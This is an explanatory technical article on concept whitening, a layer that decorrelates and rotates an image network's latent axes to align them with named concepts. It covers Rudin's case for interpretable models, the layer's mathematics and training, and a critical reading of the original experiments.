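# Concept Whitening: aligning a neural network's internal axes with known concepts

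## Why Rudin's group builds interpretability into the network

Concept whitening is a layer for neural networks that classify images. It ties chosen axes of the network's internal representation to named concepts, such as "airplane" or "bed". Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2020. The layer replaces batch normalization, a standard component, and removes the correlations between its channels. It then rotates the result so that each chosen axis responds strongly to examples of its concept. The aim is to let a person see what the network has computed up to that layer. A separate and harder question is how much that person can learn from an axis's name about what the network uses.

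### Basic terms

An image classifier passes a picture through a long series of layers, called hidden layers when they lie between the picture and the final label. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, each hidden layer applies a set of filters. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers (the feature map) that records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the picture. If each channel is reduced to one number, the layer's output is a point in a space with one axis per channel, called the latent space.

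Batch normalization gives each channel zero mean and unit variance over a batch of images, but correlated channels stay correlated. In this literature, a concept is a property that people have a name for and that the researcher defines for the network with a set of example images, such as pictures of beds for "bed". The concept need not be one of the labels the network must predict.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

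The layer belongs to a research program whose best-known statement is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand. The common practice was to train a black box and explain it afterwards (post hoc). Rudin argued that this is the wrong order for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment.

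Rudin's main argument is that an explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of them.

Even if an imitation matched the original model's predictions, it could use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an imitation can use race even when the original uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a list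 of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

That last comparison also supports the other half of her argument, that simple models often match complex ones. She bases this claim on the Rashomon effect, which is that many datasets admit many different models that are about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models in a given class that perform about as well as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model all predicted default with a test accuracy between 69.7% and 73.8%. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and an additive model that a person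 can read scored highest. The models also relied on different variables. Scrambling one risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted decision trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. This supports the point made about COMPAS, that a model's accuracy does not reveal what it depends on.

A large Rashomon set contains simple models if every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one. If the set has room for m balls of radius δ whose centres are at least 2δ apart, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least m of them. Rudin and colleagues attribute large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so training performance becomes a poorer guide to test performance. The analyst notices overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models, in which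 a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best.

Rudin still holds this view. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an August 2026 interview with AIhub, she says that loan, crime and many healthcare data are too noisy to support very complex models, and that her group now has proofs where it used to have only experiments. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can correct the output, as with organ outlines on a medical scan. She says "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody has settled what interpretability would mean for them.

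### The objection, and the problem of images

Crook, Schlüter and Speith make the strongest published objection in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023). They find no rigorous support for two assumptions in Rudin's 2018 argument, that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. Even if a simple model exists, it can be hard to find. Finding an optimal decision tree, for example, is NP-hard, and a fair comparison would allow the same amount of time for reverse-engineering a black box. Their main counterexample is images and language, where researchers spent decades designing features by hand, with inadequate results, until deep networks learned their own.

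They also think the fidelity argument does not rule out all post hoc methods. It fits those that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but a method that reads the network's internals can be tested. Adebayo and colleagues devised such a test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction, and some methods passed while others failed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists the same study among the critics' evidence, since some methods gave reassuring explanations of networks that had never been trained. Both readings are fair, because some post hoc methods fail badly but this does not show that all of them must.

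I know of no point-by-point answer from Rudin, but her later work meets part of the objection.

The noise theory gives a reason to expect large Rashomon sets, and new algorithms have cut the search time. A seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, with about 72% accuracy, took 8.1 seconds to find. That simple models lie close to complex ones is still an assumption, though a plausible one for decision trees.

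None of this carries over to images, a limit Rudin (2025) acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label is not random, and very complex networks dominate computer vision. Simple models can still do well on noiseless data if the classes lie far apart, as with the handwritten digits of MNIST, but such problems are easy. The closeness assumption is also doubtful for images, since a short list of rules about individual pixels is not a plausible substitute for a network.

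Rudin and her critics agree that image tasks need a large network with learned features. This leaves a more modest version of the 2018 argument, that a designer can build some interpretability into such a network without losing accuracy. No theorem supports this claim, and researchers have to test it one architecture at a time.

### Two ways to constrain an image network

In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one with domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. The usual constraint for tabular data is sparsity. For photographs, they propose either reasoning from past cases or "disentanglement", which gives each concept its own path through the network.

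The group's prototype network takes the first approach. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) add a layer that learns typical parts of each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and match each of these prototypes to a patch of a real training image. The network then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Because the network computes its answer from these similarities, nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the same network without the prototype layer. However, Rudin told Quanta Magazine (*The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, 2023) that interpretable models are much harder to train. Prototypes are also not always self-explanatory, and the survey mentions a later method by Nauta and colleagues for finding which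 visual characteristic a given prototype responds to.

Concept whitening takes the other route. The survey lists ten open challenges:

1. sparse logical models, such as decision trees
2. scoring systems
3. sparse additive models
4. case-based reasoning, which includes prototype networks
5. complete supervised disentanglement of neural networks
6. disentanglement without supervision
7. dimension reduction for visualising data
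8. models with physical or causal constraints
9. the study of the Rashomon set
10. interpretable reinforcement learning

The fifth is the home of concept whitening. "Supervised" means that the researcher names the concepts in advance. For a concept c, a neuron and a layer, Rudin and colleagues write the goal as

Signal(c, neuron) = Signal(c, layer).

All the information a layer carries about lamps should pass through the lamp neuron. Ordinary networks fall well short of this. For example, one neuron in a standard network responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Rudin's group doesn't want to solve this by training a separate lamp detector, because the main task may need only the lamp's light and not its body.

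The survey says concept whitening can "fully disentangle" the latent space for a few chosen concepts. Chen and Rudin co-wrote the survey, so they are judging their own method, and their judgment is too generous. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than the equation, because two uncorrelated axes can both carry information about beds.

The survey lists several unsolved problems. The method leaves some neurons in a layer unconstrained. Each concept needs its own set of example images, so constraining every neuron in a 500-neuron layer would take 500 sets. The method also works on one layer at a time, although simple concepts such as color belong in early layers and objects in later ones. Someone has to choose the concepts, and in a test on skin lesions the available labels may not have included the concept most important to the network. How the network gets from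 the concepts to its answer often remains a black box. For that step, Chen, Bei and Rudin used a measure of variable importance, which the survey describes as post hoc.

### The geometric case against concept vectors

The fidelity argument applies only weakly to methods that read a network's internals, so Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, needed a different argument against the closest alternative, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images in the latent space of a trained network. The concept vector is the direction that points across the classifier's boundary towards the stripes. TCAV then measures whether a small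 step in that direction raises the score of a class such as "zebra". The user can choose the concept after the network is trained, which concept whitening does not allow.

Chen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not arrange the latent space to suit this procedure. A concept's examples may not lie together in a region that a linear classifier can separate, and even if they do, directions can be misleading.

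Suppose first that the data lie far from the origin, with the examples of one concept centred on (10, 11) and those of another on (11, 10). The directions from the origin to these two centres have a cosine similarity of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. Subtracting the midpoint makes them point in opposite directions. According to the paper, this problem is fairly easy to fix, for instance by analysing the output of a batch normalization layer.

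An elongated cloud of data is harder to correct. Suppose two channels each have zero mean and unit variance but a correlation of 0.9, so the points form a long, thin diagonal shape. Concepts centred on (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 2) then have a cosine similarity of 0.96, though they lie on opposite sides of the long axis. Batch normalization does not help, because it leaves the correlation in place. Whitening shrinks the long direction and stretches the short one, which reduces the similarity to 0.44.

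The objection is sound for methods that represent a concept by the direction from the origin to its examples, but it is weaker against TCAV than the paper suggests. The boundary of TCAV's classifier depends on the difference between two groups of images, so a shift that moves all the data together cancels out, and a well-fitted boundary can also allow for some of the elongation. The more general point still holds that a concept vector may also respond to related concepts, and only a test on the particular network can show how much.

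### Concept bottlenecks and unassigned axes

Concept whitening also had a rival among networks with built-in concepts. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), split a network into two functions. The function g turns the input x into k concept values, such as a score for bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and f turns those values into the prediction, such as the severity of arthritis:

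ŷ = f(g(x)).

The prediction depends on the image only through the k concept values. A doctor who sees a wrong value can correct it and watch the prediction change. But the list of concepts has to be good enough for the whole task.

Concept whitening imposes no such condition. In a layer with 512 channels and three concepts, only three axes are named, but the later layers receive all 512. This makes it easy to keep the network's accuracy, since the other 509 axes can carry information that the three concepts miss. It also means that a "bed" axis can respond perfectly to beds while the network recognises bedrooms mostly by other means.

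In slides for a talk on the method, Chen and colleagues say of the bottleneck models that "they didn't disentangle", because a network can classify every concept correctly while its concept values remain correlated, so that the value for one concept also carries information about another. Whitening addresses this real weakness by separating the axes from one another. However, it does not determine how much the prediction depends on the named axes, whereas a bottleneck guarantees that the prediction passes through the named values.

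Chen and colleagues class their layer as inherently interpretable, but add that it "only enlightens what the network is doing" and does not give a full understanding of its computations. They write that explaining every step would require more constraints, which would make the network less flexible.

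## How the layer whitens, rotates and is trained

The layer's whitening and rotation steps use different data. The main task trains the features that enter the layer, while the concept examples determine only the rotation, which limits what the name on an axis can mean.

### Whitening leaves the rotation open

Take a batch of n samples in a layer with d channels, and write it as a matrix Z with d rows and n columns, so that each column is one point of the latent space. The layer computes the mean μ of the columns and subtracts it from each of them, which centres the data on the origin. It then computes the covariance matrix

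Σ = (1/n)(Z − μ1ᵀ)(Z − μ1ᵀ)ᵀ,

where 1 is a column of n ones. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each channel, and the other entries hold the covariances between channels. Whitening multiplies the centred data by a matrix W that satisfies

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

The new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ, which equals the identity matrix I. Every channel now has variance 1, and no two channels are correlated.

Many matrices W meet this condition. An orthogonal matrix Q has columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, so QᵀQ = I, and multiplying by Qᵀ rotates or reflects the data without stretching them. If the data have covariance I, they still do after this multiplication, because QᵀIQ = I. Whitened data have the same spread in every direction, so their covariance gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write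 every whitening matrix as the same rescaling, Σ^(−1/2), followed by an orthogonal matrix.

Chen and colleagues use this freedom to place the concepts. Their layer outputs

QᵀW(Z − μ1ᵀ),

and the concept examples determine Q.

The choice of W still matters for training. PCA whitening rotates the data onto the eigenvectors of Σ, ordered from greatest to least variance, and then rescales each axis. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the data back, which keeps the whitened channels as close to the original ones as any whitening can. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that PCA whitening can make training fail. If two directions have similar variances, their order can change from one batch to the next, which swaps the two channels. On the MNIST digits, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as well as random guessing. Concept whitening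 uses ZCA. A swap would be especially harmful here because Q puts each concept on its axis only if the incoming channels keep their places.

### The objective for Q

Suppose there are k concepts, and let mⱼ be the mean of the whitened examples of concept j. The layer assigns this concept to the axis qⱼ, which is column j of Q, and a point's activation on the axis is its projection onto qⱼ. Chen and colleagues choose Q to make the examples of each concept score as high as possible on their own axis, on average:

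maximise q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + q_kᵀm_k, subject to QᵀQ = I.

The objective has no term for images that lack the concept, and it doesn't directly penalise a concept for scoring on another concept's axis. It does penalise this indirectly. Rotation preserves lengths, so the squared scores of mⱼ on all d axes always add up to the same total, and a higher score on its own axis leaves less for the others. The objective also doesn't depend on the axes that have no concept, so these can rotate freely among themselves.

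### Two concepts that whitening separates

A case with two channels can be worked by hand. Let

Σ = [[5, 3], [3, 5]],

and let the examples of two concepts, after centring, have the means A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3). The cosine similarity of A and B is 6/10 = 0.6.

The data spread most along the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 8, and least along (1, −1), with variance 2. PCA whitening, which is easier to follow by hand than ZCA, measures each point along these two directions and divides each coordinate by the standard deviation in that direction, √8 or √2. A becomes (1, 1) and B becomes (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine has fallen to 0.

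Neither concept lies on an axis yet. With B assigned to axis 1 and A to axis 2, each scores 1 on its own axis, so the objective is 2. A 45° rotation moves B to (1.41, 0) and A to (0, 1.41), raising the objective to 2.83. This is the maximum because each concept's whole length now lies along its own axis.

ZCA whitening would have put A at (1.41, 0) and B at (0, 1.41) without any further rotation, but only because the numbers in this example are symmetrical. In a real network, nothing in ZCA whitening makes the channels line up with the concepts.

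### Two concepts that whitening leaves together

If Σ stays the same but the means move to A = (3, 2) and B = (2, 3), their cosine is 12/13, or 0.92. Whitening maps them to (1.25, 0.5) and (1.25, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.72. The best rotation is again 45°, but each concept then scores 1.24 on its own axis and 0.53 on the other's. A typical image of A would therefore score clearly above zero on B's axis, even though the two axes are uncorrelated over the whole dataset.

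Whitening decorrelates axes, which is a fact about all the images that went into Σ. It does not decorrelate concepts. If a and b are the centred means of two concepts before whitening, the inner product of their whitened means is

(Wa)ᵀ(Wb) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

This is 0 for the means (3, 1) and (1, 3), and 1.31 for (3, 2) and (2, 3). Neither the whitening matrix W nor the rotation Q appears on the right-hand side, so only different features could change the overlap.

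Such an overlap can arise even between largely unrelated concepts. In the example with (3, 2) and (2, 3), both whitened means have the same large first coordinate, 1.25. Two sets of concept images might share an offset like this because both show closely cropped objects while the main data set shows whole scenes. The layer would not remove this offset, because it computes μ and Σ from the main data. The original training script also keeps concept batches out of these statistics, according to the documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.ConceptWhitening*, a current version of the layer in PyTorch Concepts.

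### Training in alternating steps

Chen and colleagues alternate between the main task and the concepts. Let Φ stand for the layers before concept whitening, with weights θ, and g for the layers after it, with weights ω. An ordinary training step takes a batch of m labelled images and changes θ and ω by gradient descent to reduce the classification loss

(1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(g(Qᵀψ(Φ(xᵢ; θ)); ω), yᵢ),

where ψ is centring and whitening, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is the cross-entropy. Q stays fixed. The layer recomputes μ and W from each batch, and it keeps running averages of both for use on new images after training.

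After every 20 batches, the procedure updates Q and holds everything else fixed:

1. It draws a batch of examples of each concept and runs them through the network.
2. It builds a matrix G whose column j is −mⱼ for each named axis and zero for every other axis. This is the gradient of the objective with its sign reversed.
3. It averages G with earlier values, so that one unusual batch does not swing the axes.
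4. It searches for a good step length η and updates Q.

An ordinary gradient step would break the condition QᵀQ = I, because the objective is linear in Q and can always grow if the columns get longer. The layer therefore uses the Cayley transform,

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ.

Here A is a matrix that changes sign when transposed, not the concept mean from the example. For any such matrix, the product of the two bracketed factors is an exact rotation. Chen and colleagues took both this update and the search for η from Wen and Yin's *A Feasible Method for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints*.

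The example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows why the search is needed. If Q starts as the identity after PCA whitening, one update turns the axes by an angle of 2·arctan(η). With η = 0.1, they turn by 11° and the objective rises from 2 to 2.36. With η = 0.41, they turn by 45° and the objective reaches its maximum of 2.83. With η = 1, they turn by 90° and the objective is back at 2. Chen and colleagues report that a fixed learning rate did not work well for them.

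### What the concept examples can change

The concept examples affect training only through G, which changes only Q, so they do not directly change θ or teach the network to detect beds. Training uses them to turn an axis towards the direction in which the network's existing features respond most to beds, as far as the other concepts allow. If the features mix up beds and sofas, the "bed" axis will too. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the concept labels train the features themselves.

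The rotation still affects the main task indirectly. Concept whitening replaces batch normalization, which usually sits just before a nonlinear step, such as one that sets negative values to zero. This step acts on each axis separately, so rotating the axes changes what the later layers receive. Training on the main task then adjusts θ and ω to the new axes. If a purely linear layer came next instead, its weights could undo the rotation completely, and the network could compute exactly the same function with or without named axes.

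Chen and colleagues contrast their method with post hoc ones because "it shapes the latent space through training". That is true of the whitening, but the concept alignment is closer to a post hoc method than this wording suggests. With frozen features, a researcher could whiten the latent space of a finished network and compute the same rotation afterwards. Training with the rotation in place lets the later layers learn to work with the rotated axes.

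### From feature maps to activation values

So far each image has been a single point, but a convolutional layer represents it as a grid of h × w positions with d channels. The concept whitening layer treats every position as a separate sample. It reshapes a batch of n images into a matrix with d rows and hwn columns, whitens and rotates the matrix, and restores the grid. This mixes channels but not positions, so the feature map on the "bed" axis still shows where in the image the response occurs.

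Chen and colleagues score a whole image on an axis by reducing the map to one number, the activation value. They tried four ways to do this: taking the mean of the map, its maximum, the mean of its positive values, or the mean after max pooling, which replaces each small block of the map with its largest value.

A small object might produce a 4 × 4 map with 5 at one position and −1 at the other fifteen. The mean is −0.63, the maximum and the positive mean are both 5, and the mean after max-pooling in 2 × 2 blocks is 0.5. A uniform texture might produce a map with 1 everywhere, which gives 1 by all four methods. The small object therefore scores far above the texture by the maximum but below it by the plain mean.

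Chen and colleagues compared the four by AUC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random non-example (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They tested the 2nd and 16th layers of ResNet18, a standard image network.

| Activation value | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
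| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Mean after max pooling | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

They chose the mean after max pooling. It scores best in only two of the six columns but is never more than 0.018 behind the best, whereas the maximum does badly on airplanes and beds in layer 2 and the plain mean does badly on beds and people in layer 16. They explain that early layers have large maps, so the average covers many blocks and behaves like a mean, while late layers have small maps, so it behaves more like a maximum.

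In an early layer, the choice of activation value also partly determines what a named axis responds to, because the objective for Q uses the same value. In layer 2, the images that score highest on the "bed" axis have warm colors if the activation value is the mean after max pooling, but boundaries between colors if it is the maximum. For "person", the top images have dense texture with the plain mean, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights with the mean after max pooling. Each comparison uses the same concept examples and the same layer.

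### Solving for Q directly

Chen and colleagues search for Q with gradient steps because they conclude that finding the best Q directly is intractable. They describe the search as a linear programme with quadratic constraints, a class of problems that is "generally NP-hard". With plain mean activations and fixed features, however, this particular problem is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

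Put the concept means into a d × d matrix M, with mⱼ in column j and zeros in the columns of unassigned axes. The objective is then the trace of QᵀM, the sum of its diagonal entries. A singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. Therefore

trace(QᵀM) = trace(S·VᵀQᵀU).

The product VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values in S. The trace reaches that sum when VᵀQᵀU = I, which means Q = UVᵀ. *Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) gives a short proof for an objective of the same form, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) credits the solution to Schönemann. In the worked examples, the singular values add up to 2.83 for the means (3, 1) and (1, 3) and to 2.47 for (3, 2) and (2, 3), which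 matches the scores found by hand.

UVᵀ may include a reflection, in which case Cayley updates starting from a rotation cannot reach it. This makes no difference if the layer has an axis with no assigned concept, because reversing that axis turns UVᵀ into a rotation without changing the objective.

The exact solution does not apply to the version Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, which measures activation after max pooling. The activation then depends on which position in each block has the largest response, and that position can change as the axis turns, so the objective is no longer linear in Q. One could hold these positions fixed, solve for Q, find the new positions and repeat. The objective would never fall, but the process might stop short of the best rotation.

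*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the same whitening and rotation to the penultimate hidden layer of a graph network for materials, and also finds the rotation by gradient steps. This case is simpler because each sample is a single vector and needs no pooling. With the plain mean objective, a singular value decomposition would give the best rotation for any fixed set of features, which would show whether a weak concept axis comes from the features or from an incomplete search.

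### Estimating W, and the cost of the layer

Computing W exactly takes an eigenvalue decomposition, which graphics processors handle slowly. Chen and colleagues use an approximation that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, built from repeated matrix multiplication. It first divides Σ by its trace, so that the eigenvalues of the result, Σ_N, add up to 1 and the iteration converges. Starting from P₀ = I, it then repeats

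Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N)

for T steps and sets W = P_T/√trace(Σ).

In the worked examples, the eigenvalues of Σ, 8 and 2, become 0.8 and 0.2. After one step, the whitened data have variance 0.97 along the long direction and 0.39 along the short one. After five steps, both variances are 1.00 to two decimal places.

Whitening converges more slowly in wide layers. One step can multiply the variance along a direction by at most 2.25. In a layer with 512 channels, the average direction holds 1/512 of the total variance, and five steps, the default in PyTorch Concepts, raise that to at most 0.11. Directions that start with little variance therefore still have little afterward, and the axes may stay somewhat correlated unless the layer runs more steps. Huang and colleagues consider this helpful for training, because a small batch gives poor estimates of those directions. It is a drawback for interpretation,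 because the argument for separate axes assumes complete whitening.

The layer needs little extra computation. According to the operation counts in *Iterative Normalization*, five whitening steps for 64 images with 512 channels and 7 × 7 maps take about a third as much computation as one ordinary 3 × 3 convolution. Training updates Q once every 20 batches, and each update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions. Chen and colleagues saw no significant slowdown compared with batch normalization.

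The method starts with a network already trained on the main task, replaces one batch normalization layer with concept whitening, and continues training. The network usually converges within one epoch, a single pass over the data, with little change in accuracy.

After training, μ, W and Q are constants, so the layer applies the same fixed linear map at each position of the image. Merging that map into the convolution before it lets the finished network run with the same amount of computation as an ordinary one.

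## What the authors' own experiments show

Chen and colleagues ran most of their 2020 tests on Places365, a collection of photographs that a network has to sort by type of scene, such as "bedroom" or "airfield". They took the concepts from MS COCO, a separate collection in which people have drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object, and used crops of those boxes as the examples of each concept. The network therefore learned scenes from whole photographs but learned its concept axes from close-ups of single objects.

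### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues added concept whitening to four networks already trained on Places365 and trained each for one more epoch. They averaged each figure for concept whitening over five runs, with three randomly chosen concepts per run, and over different positions of the new layer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses.

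| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, concept whitening | Top-1 change | Top-5, original | Top-5, concept whitening | Top-5 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 | 84.6 | 84.2 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 | +0.4 |

No average changes by more than 0.6 points. The small gains for ResNet50 and DenseNet161 may come from the extra epoch, since the paper mentions no such epoch for the original networks.

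The loss in accuracy depends on where the concept whitening layer goes. ResNet18 scores 53.9% or 54.0% with it at layers 2 to 12, 53.7% at layer 14 and 53.5% at layer 16, one point below the original network. Most of the other tests use layer 16, where the concept axes are usually purest but the loss in accuracy is largest. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues found a similar pattern with a later version of the method. ResNet18 lost more accuracy on Places365 when they changed its deepest layer. They suggest that late layers are specialized for the final prediction and have less room for an extra constraint.

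Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The test stopped at nine concepts, which is few for a layer with 512 axes. In their talk slides, Chen and colleagues summarise the accuracy results as "No sacrifice in accuracy", which is fair for the two larger networks but slightly overstated for ResNet18.

### Separation between concepts

The next test measures how far apart the concepts lie in the latent space. For two concepts p and q, Chen and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of every image of p with every image of q and call the average d_pq. The same average within one concept is d_pp. They then calculate the ratio

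d_pq / √(d_pp · d_qq).

A ratio near 1 means that images of two different concepts are about as similar as images of the same concept. The test used layer 16 of ResNet18 and seven concepts. One of the networks tested had batch normalization and an additional loss that trained the first few axes to classify the concepts.

| Layer 16 of ResNet18 | Average ratio | Average similarity between concepts |
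|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Batch normalization with concept loss | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The ratio is a fairer measure than the larger fall from 0.74 to 0.05, because whitening also makes images of the same concept less similar to each other. Dividing 0.05 by the ratio of 0.35 gives a within-concept similarity of roughly 0.14, compared with about 0.79 in the standard network.

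The cosines are good evidence that whitening separates concepts, but not that the named axes align with their concepts. Apart from any effect of pooling, the cosines don't depend on the rotation Q, so they would be the same if Q pointed the "bed" axis in a different direction. A network with whitening but no concept rotation would have been a useful control, and it would probably have scored about as well.

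Chen and colleagues conclude from the network trained with the concept loss that a network can classify concepts well without making them orthogonal. Concepts can also be orthogonal even if no axis detects them well.

They also plotted the correlation between every pair of axes at seven layers. Many correlations are strong with batch normalization, and almost all are near zero with concept whitening. The layer computes W to remove these correlations, so the result is guaranteed by construction. The plots show only that the approximate whitening still works on test images.

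### Purity of the named axes

Chen and colleagues tested each named axis by scoring held-out crops of all 80 MS COCO concepts on it. They computed the AUC with crops of the axis's own concept as positives and crops of the other 79 as negatives. As the earlier table shows, the AUCs are much higher at layer 16 than at layer 2, reaching 0.993 for "airplane" and 0.906 for "bed".

These values are high, but they still allow many errors when most images are negatives. If the test set had 100 crops of each concept, the average airplane would rank below about 55 of the 7,900 other crops on the airplane axis, and the average bed would rank below about 740 on the bed axis.

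The paper compares concept whitening's axes with three alternatives from an ordinary network: TCAV's concept vectors, IBD's concept vectors, and the single filter with the highest AUC for each concept. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBD, which splits a network's evidence for a class into contributions from named concepts and an unexplained remainder. The comparison covers 14 concepts, including horses, buses and wine glasses, at eight layers. Concept whitening usually has the highest AUC. The error bars come from splitting the test set into five parts, so they don't show how much an axis would change after retraining.

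TCAV and IBD were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Chen and colleagues trained each TCAV and IBD vector to separate one concept's crops from random Places365 images, but tested it against crops of other concepts. A classifier trained this way can succeed partly by telling a close-up of an object from a whole scene, which does not help it tell a bed from a sofa when both are crops. Concept whitening had a little more relevant information, because seven concepts were trained together and its objective favours axes that keep them apart.

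Both rival methods could have been trained in better ways. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes "relative" concept vectors, made by training a classifier to separate one concept from others, such as stripes from dots and meshes. For IBD, Zhou and colleagues trained on labelled images with 20 negatives for every positive, and used five rounds of hard negative mining, a procedure that selects informative non-examples. The 2020 result therefore shows that concept whitening usually beats concept vectors trained against random scenes, but not whether it beats vectors trained for the specific contrast in the test.

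AUC is also an incomplete measure of purity, because it depends only on whether an axis ranks its own concept above the rest. If every bed scored between 5 and 6 on a "bed" axis and every other image scored between 0 and 1, the AUC would be a perfect 1. Yet within each range, a higher score could mean that the picture contains a window, and later layers could use that information.

This problem, called leakage, occurs in practice. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained pairs of concept bottleneck models with almost equal concept scores. In one pair, both models had a concept AUC and a task accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept value with the correct one, one model matched the accuracy of a final classifier trained on correct values. The other fell 67 percentage points short because it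 had relied on extra information in its predicted values. The experiment did not include concept whitening, but AUC has the same limitation for any concept score.

### What the axes respond to at different layers

Chen and colleagues also looked at the ten test images that score highest on each axis. At layer 16, these images match the concept the axis is named after. At layer 2, the top images for "airplane" have a pale object on a blue background, and those for "bed" have warm colors. The paper describes such properties as simpler characteristics that the network learned as approximations of the full concept.

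This is partly right, since a blue background does help to pick out airplanes (the layer 2 axis has an AUC of 0.818, well above chance). However, as the earlier comparison of activation values showed, the property also depends on how the researcher reduces a feature map to one number. The name "bed" on an early axis thus identifies the examples that Q was fitted to, and a person still has to look at the images to learn what the axis detects.

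To see which parts of an image matter, Chen and colleagues blacked out patches of 32 × 32 pixels and recorded how far the activation value fell. At layer 12, the "horse" axis depends on regions that look like horses' legs, and the "person" axis depends on hands and faces. At layer 16, the "horse" axis depends on the horse's body. In images that contain both a book and a person, each axis responds to the region that shows its own concept. When the main dataset lacks an object, some axes respond to substitutes, such as slatted wood for "bench" and tents for "umbrella". The method also worked for broader properties, including "cold", "damp", "metal" and "wood".

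Another set of plots follows a single image from layer to layer. A photograph of a blue bed ranks higher for "airplane" than for "bed" at early layers, and the order reverses at deeper ones. An orange sunset ranks high for "bed" at first and later rises for "airplane", perhaps because airplanes appear against skies. *Duke Today's Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The 'Black Box' (2020)* describes this path as part of the network's "train of thought".

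That description goes too far because each point on the path comes from a separately trained network, in which Chen and colleagues replaced a different layer. The comparison is still reasonable, since the networks share the same starting weights and had only one more epoch of training. The plots also show percentile ranks rather than raw scores. Most images score close to zero on both axes, so a small change in score can move an image a long way on the plot.

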